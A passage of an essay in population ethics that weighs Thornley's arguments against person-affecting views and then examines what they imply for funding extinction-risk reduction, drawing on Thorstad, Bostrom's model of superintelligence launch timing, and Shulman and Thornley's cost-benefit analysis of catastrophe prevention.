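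Defenders can reply that Fission Sacrifice isn't a sacrifice in the moral sense, because the people who give something up are the ones who stand to gain. Shared among eight billion people, 10¹⁷ life-branches come to 12.5 million each. At the threshold, everyone gives up one wonderful life for a 1 in 12.5 million chance of 12.5 million wonderful ones. Thornley admits that he has run out of arguments here. In his view, the enormous upfront loss and the tiny probability of any benefit account for most of what seems wrong in both cases, and the chance that he himself might benefit gives him little comfort.

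This reply is stronger than Thornley allows. Someone who dislikes Our Sacrifice because of the odds should dislike Fission Sacrifice too, and so has no reason to blame impersonal views in particular. But a person-affecting theorist may object mainly that present people would lose out for the sake of people who need never exist, and that doesn't happen in Fission Sacrifice.

St Jules says much the same about Repugnant Fission, which he thinks is worse for no one. He compares it to a choice between a wonderful life of modest length and an extraordinarily long life that is barely worth living at each moment. If adding up welfare favours the long life, he argues, the problem is how we add up welfare within a life, not person-affecting views. Thornley agrees that both kinds of view face the problem about long lives equally. He answers the appeal to the original people by arguing that every mediocre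 life-branch in Repugnant Fission belongs to a splittee continuous with a person who would have had a wonderful life, whereas many of the mediocre lives in Repugnant Transition belong to people who would otherwise not have existed. He thinks this makes Repugnant Fission harder to accept in one respect.

He also describes cases in which we would have to create a happy splittee from one person rather than relieve another person's suffering. These cases seem troubling, though a defender could call them ordinary conflicts between two existing people, one of whom stands to gain more.

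A person-affecting theorist might blame the problems raised by the fission cases on summation, expected value or the duty to do what is best. Thornley replies that people with impersonal views can reject these assumptions too. Whatever rules a person-affecting theorist uses to avoid those problems, an impersonal theorist can apply to everyone's welfare and avoid the problems raised by the original cases as well.

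That answer works well for expected value and for the duty to do what is best, but less well for summation. St Jules suggests giving full weight to a person's best life-branch and less and less to each further one. If each weight is half the one before, life-branches of welfare 1 can never add up to more than 2, so Repugnant Fission doesn't follow. Split C scores 10 + 60 + 30 = 100, so we may split Anna after all. An impersonal theorist could hardly apply this rule to everybody, because the welfare of the worst-off strangers would count for almost nothing. The rule is more tolerable among the life-branches of one person, but it still has the drawback of ranking Split B, which scores 105, above Split C. Lefty and Righty are separate people after the operation, and Righty, the worse off, would gain far more from Split C than Lefty would lose.

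Readers may prefer a shorter argument if they think that questions of personal identity are empty, meaning that we can stipulate answers to them but not discover any. On person-affecting views, what we ought to do can depend on whether someone is the same person as someone else. If our obligations can't depend on the answer to an empty question, these views are false. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it.

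### Amy and Bobby

Defenders of person-affecting views can concede a good deal about which outcomes are better, so Thornley's non-identity argument concerns what we may do. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as EJT (2024), he presents an argument for one such concession by his colleague Tomi Francis. In Francis's example, a hundred people exist with welfare 40. It would be better if they had 41 and ten billion new people also had 41. It would be better still if the original hundred had 40 and the ten billion had 100. By transitivity, this last outcome is better than the first, and the only difference between them is ten billion more happy people. A defender can accept this and still hold that we are never required to create happy people, all else equal.

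PhilPeople lists a version of the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. That version's abstract calls the argument "a dilemma over trilemmas". Narrow views face one trilemma, and wide views face another in a different case.

For narrow views, add a third option to the choice between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100: create both, each at 10. There are three possibilities:

- **We may still create Amy alone at 1.** But creating both is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life and is perfectly equal.
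- **We may create both at 10.** But this is much worse for Bobby than 100, and it gives Amy only a mediocre life.
- **We may create only Bobby.** Then adding an option that is itself wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley calls this last implication Losers Can Dislodge Winners. It resembles a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

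St Jules thinks the comparison misleads, because nothing about cherry pie explains the switch, whereas differences in harm can explain the verdict of a narrow view such as harm-minimisation. If we can create only Amy or only Bobby, neither is harmed, since each exists in only one outcome. If we can also create both, then creating Amy alone leaves her 9 below what she could have had, creating both leaves Bobby 90 below, and creating Bobby alone harms nobody. The option of creating both matters, even though we shouldn't choose it, because it means Amy could have been better off. It is still odd that someone could make it permissible to create Amy alone just by removing an option that we would never be allowed to take, but this is the least damaging of the three results.

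Narrow views still permit us to create Amy rather than Bobby when those are the only options. The philosopher David Boonin defends that verdict, but Risberg's *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* shows that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone whose life is well worth living.

Wide views avoid all this by requiring us to create Bobby, but they have trouble when the choices come one after the other. Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy at 1, and that pulling a right lever prevents Bobby from existing at 100. We decide about the left lever first. If someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and wide views forbid pulling both. Now untie them. Thornley reasons as follows:

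1. If tying the levers together makes no moral difference, it is still wrong to pull both.
2. So once we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. If past choices make no moral difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we left the other alone.
4. So we must create Bobby, which is what person-affecting theorists deny.

A defender of a wide view must therefore let permissibility depend on whether the levers are tied or on what we did in the past. Making it depend on the past leads to odd advice. If a friend once declined to have a child who would have had welfare 101, and could now have a different child with welfare 100, a view that always forbids ending up with only the worse-off child forbids having this one, however wonderful its life would be. Making permissibility depend on what the friend foresaw or intended softens the verdict, but the friend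 may have foreseen both choices.

One commenter objected that Amy and Bobby are only hypothetical, so we shouldn't treat them as particular people with interests. Thornley replied that the cases work just as well if we describe them as choices about which sperm and egg to combine. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, doesn't expect a single theory to settle what is best for both existing and possible people. He asks only that we take easy steps to consider the people we might create. On his view, having Amy on a whim when we could easily have had Bobby shows that we didn't take those steps, but a good reason can excuse the choice.

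Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case in which we have four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even though the button for Bobby alone is available, which goes against the spirit of a wide view.

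St Jules has a better answer. Before we touch either lever, any plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong, because a plan that ends with Bobby alone is still available. Once Amy exists, that plan is no longer available, so we may decline to create Bobby. If we did something wrong, it was failing to commit earlier. Permissibility therefore depends on whether the levers are tied, but St Jules accepts this because tying them changes what we can still do.

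Thornley asks for whose sake we should have committed ourselves. It wasn't for Amy's, and if it was for Bobby's, then existing seems to be better for Bobby than not existing. St Jules replies with an analogy to promises, drawing on the philosopher Johann Frick. We have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them, but if we make one, it is better to make one we will keep than one we will break. Similarly, we need not create anyone, but if we do, it is better to create someone whose life will go well. This gives wide views a rationale, but not the one that many person-affecting theorists started from. It implies that creating Bobby is better than creating Amy even though it is better for nobody, which violates the Person-Affecting Restriction.

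## What the arguments change about priorities

Someone who gives up person-affecting views could accept a critical-set view instead of the total view. Some critical-set views subtract a single amount, called the critical level, from each life's welfare. Others, called critical-range views, use a range of amounts and rank one population at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well at every point in the range.

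### Where one life stops and another starts

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount for each life, so applying them requires counting lives. Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a new person, Leah. At the lowest setting nothing changes, and at the highest a different person walks out. Suppose the years before the machine have welfare 5, the years after it have 4, and the critical level is 4. If this is all one life, it contributes 5 + 4 − 4 = 5. If it is two lives, they contribute (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1. So at some setting, replacing a few more cells reduces the value from 5 to 1. A defender can phase the subtraction in gradually as the person changes. But then the value of creating a duplicate of Tutankhamun depends on how closely it resembles him, and a scientist choosing between the duplicate and an entirely new person might need to find out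 details such as whether Tutankhamun liked honey. Requiring a life to be continuous in space and time avoids this problem. However, a wonderful life interrupted by brief gaps in existence would then count as many short lives, each with its own subtraction. With enough gaps, a population of such lives would be worse than a population of awful ones. Fission causes similar trouble if we subtract again at each split, and if we don't, the Repugnant Conclusion returns with branches of a life in place of lives.

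A defender can reply that a view which counts lives will of course be sensitive to how many there are. Thornley accepts that one could reason this way, but finds it hard to believe that so much depends on a few severed synapses. The size of the drop also depends on the critical level. With a level of 0.5, turning one life into two would lower the value by only 0.5. The machine is therefore a bigger problem for high critical levels, which are also the ones that most reduce the value of survival.

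### Survival or quality

Thornley illustrates the practical effect with a donor who has £1 billion. Humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct this century and a 90% chance of surviving, in which case 10¹⁶ people will live with an average welfare of 10. The donor can give to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and cut the risk of extinction to 9.9%. Alternatively, the donor can give to Emergent Ventures, which funds ideas for improving society, and raise average welfare to 10.01. These are the expected values, in units of 10¹⁶:

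| Critical level | Cut extinction risk | Raise average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 0.901 × 10 = 9.010 | 0.9 × 10.01 = 9.009 |
| 1 | 0.901 × 9 = 8.109 | 0.9 × 9.01 = 8.109 |
| 4 | 0.901 × 6 = 5.406 | 0.9 × 6.01 = 5.409 |

The total view favours survival, a critical level of 4 favours quality, and the verdict flips at a critical level of 1. On a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 4, neither option is at least as good as the other. (The text of Thornley's manuscript describes the cut as one from 10% to 9.99%, but the sums use 9.9%. A cut to 9.99% would be worth only 9.001, and even the total view would then favour quality.)

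A critical level of 4 changes the result because it lowers the value of an extra life from 10 to 6 without changing the value of making everyone slightly better off. Moving from that level to the total view therefore makes survival two-thirds more valuable relative to quality of life. That is enough to decide this example, where the options are almost equal, but many real choices won't be so close. If the same money cut the risk to 9.8%, spending it on survival would be better at any critical level below 5.5.

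Thornley concludes that we should shift some of our credence towards the total view. In this example the shift would have to be large to favour survival. If we weight the two views by our credence in them and measure value on the same scale for both, survival is better only if we are more than 75% confident in the total view, with the rest of our credence in a critical level of 4.

A critical level close to the average welfare of future people makes their survival much less valuable. If that average is 10, their survival is worth almost nothing at a critical level of 9.9, and is worse than extinction at any level above 10. Someone who already had a low critical level need not change their priorities much, but giving up a person-affecting view can raise the value of the nuclear donation in the original example from half an hour to 700 years.

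### What the argument still needs

Even if every argument against person-affecting views succeeds, they establish only that future people's good lives give us a reason to make sure those people exist. Giving priority to preventing extinction takes several more premises:

- Future lives will be good on average, or above the critical level if there is one. Some longtermists doubt this enough to put preventing future suffering first.
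- If humanity survives the next century or so, it will probably last a long time and have a large population.
- Expected value, or some similar rule, is the right way to compare a small change in the probability of an enormous benefit with a smaller benefit that is certain.
- We can reduce the risk at a reasonable price.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) mainly argues against the second premise. He works with a broadly totalist population axiology, so arguments about person-affecting views don't rebut his objections.

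The choice between two donations relied on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, 10¹⁷ people will live over the next billion years. But later centuries have risks of their own. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, humanity can expect to last for about one century divided by that risk. At 1% per century, this comes to about 100 centuries and 10¹² lives. The nuclear donation is then worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹² × 70 years, or about two and a half days. The malaria donation is still worth 70 years, so even on the total view it is worth ten thousand times as much.

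Thorstad applies this reasoning to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, which would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad adds the risk of extinction from all sources, and then asks what happens if the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century:

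| Total extinction risk per century | Programme lowers biological risk in every century | Programme lowers it in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |
| 1% | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 |

By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. On these figures, a high existential risk makes any one reduction less valuable, because the people it saves will probably soon face another disaster. Longtermists, however, often cite high estimates of that risk to show how urgent the problem is.

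Longtermists can avoid this result if risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Surviving this century would then secure a very long future. AI might be the best reason to believe the hypothesis. A superintelligence that did what we wanted could protect humanity against most other dangers, though AI is also a large part of the current risk.

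A second reply is that we are uncertain about the background risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and at 0.01%, 10,000. Someone who finds these two figures equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same expectation, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Even a modest credence in a very long future can therefore account for most of the expected value. In the choice between two donations, a 10% chance that survival leads to the full 10¹⁷ lives is enough to make the nuclear donation as good as the malaria one.

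Thorstad's objection about population size is less damaging. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion, whereas Thornley's Good Future has ten billion people per century. A tenfold fall in population would reduce the value of survival by a factor of 10, while a 1% risk per century reduces it by a factor of 100,000. The future population might also be far larger than these models suggest if digital minds could have welfare.

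### How much AI risk to accept

In the case of AI, counting only people who are already alive can reverse the usual advice about risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for them to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If the launch went well, he supposes, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Compared with never launching, it raises life expectancy if

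(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the promise of extremely long lives. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Besides never launching, Bostrom considers waiting to launch while researchers make AI safer. In his simplest model of this, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during each year of waiting, before they can benefit. If safety work reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the model implies that present people should stop waiting once the risk is down to about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they would wait eight months.

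The same formula gives a very different answer if we care only about humanity's long-term survival. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime. Suppose this chance is 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century, and that a successful launch would remove it. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 0.1%, which takes roughly 50 years from the same starting point. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but notes that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they make existential catastrophe less likely.

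Person-affecting theorists don't have to accept a 19% chance of killing everyone. They can object to imposing such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, or give less weight to the thirteenth century of someone's life than to the first. Many people alive today care about their grandchildren and whether humanity continues, and a count of their own life-years leaves this out. Bostrom finds that discounting later years often makes a longer wait optimal, while giving priority to the old and the sick favours an earlier launch. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that his models alone don't settle policy.

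### Preventing catastrophes without longtermism

Governments have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe even if only people alive today count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the usual longtermist argument. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a minuscule reduction in the risk is worth extreme sacrifices now. A government that followed this reasoning might pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose it on them.

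Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to regulations such as road safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

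The figure for AI is the least certain of the three. Ord reached it by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Other estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite range from a median of 5% among machine learning researchers to Joseph Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070. These estimates date from 2020 to 2022, and AI has changed a lot since then. If human-level AI arrives in the coming decade, spreading the risk evenly over a century also understates the danger in that decade. But Ord's figure may overstate the risk of extinction, because it covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent AI takeover that could leave most people alive.

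Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The calculation then goes as follows:

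1. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

So the package is worth its cost even without counting benefits to anyone else. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

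The weakest part of the case is the claim that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That reduction is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which doesn't seem like much, and the package would still break even at 0.06 points. The up to $10 billion they allow for AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 points. The pandemic spending would be worthwhile just for making another COVID-19 less likely, even if it did nothing to prevent unprecedented disasters.

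Safety research also avoids most of the conflict in Bostrom's models, because it can make AI safer without making present people wait. Slowing AI down is harder to justify on their behalf, since it might delay cures they need.

The same figures are less favourable for a private donor. Worldwide, a reduction of 0.1 points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than $7 million, but far more than the $4,500 that saves a child from malaria. Even a reduction of 0.5 points would still cost $16,000 per life. A donor who wants to save present lives should therefore still fund bed nets against malaria. If future people count in full and the risk in later centuries is 1%, survival is worth another 10¹² lives, and the package does better than bed nets even if only one global catastrophe in ten would end humanity. This donor therefore needs longtermism to justify choosing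 the package over bed nets, although governments can justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes without it.

### How much this leaves out

Cost-benefit analysis gives little support to what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which help humanity in the long run but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge from which a small group could rebuild civilisation. They argue that governments should still fund these goods up to citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning the amount citizens would pay for them on moral grounds. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists can try to raise this amount by persuading people, and surveys suggest there is room to do so. In one, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them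 to consider the long-term consequences.

Shulman and Thornley claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and later ones reduce risk by less and less. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but a second measure that halves the other chance removes only a quarter of a point. This makes diminishing returns plausible, though it doesn't show how steep they are. On the total view, even a small remaining difference could matter enormously. If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, leaving 0.01 percentage points of avoidable risk means losing 10¹³ lives in expectation. The better argument for the cost-benefit policy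 is that no democracy would adopt the stronger one.

Ord objected to the claim about overshooting when Shulman and Thornley posted an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. He argued that people can care equally about everyone, whenever they live, and still accept limits on the sacrifices morality demands of us or allows us to force on others. Most of us think that people in other countries matter equally without concluding that we must give up nearly everything for them. Ord also pointed out that people can regard extinction as especially bad for other reasons, such as not wanting to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000. He suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its annual output on protecting its future, which he thought wasn't very different from what the chapter recommends.

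The authors replied that they were targeting only the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of good lives the future could contain. They agreed that other arguments don't overshoot, but said that these are of little use to governments in deciding how much risk reduction per billion dollars makes a measure worth funding.

Ord is right that longtermists can avoid overshooting. They can deny that we must always do what is best, just as an impersonal theorist can to reject Our Sacrifice. But a finance ministry can use a limit on sacrifice only to decide when to stop, and most governments are far from that limit. With cost-benefit analysis, it can also decide which measures to fund first, though the analysis counts future generations only as much as present citizens care about them.
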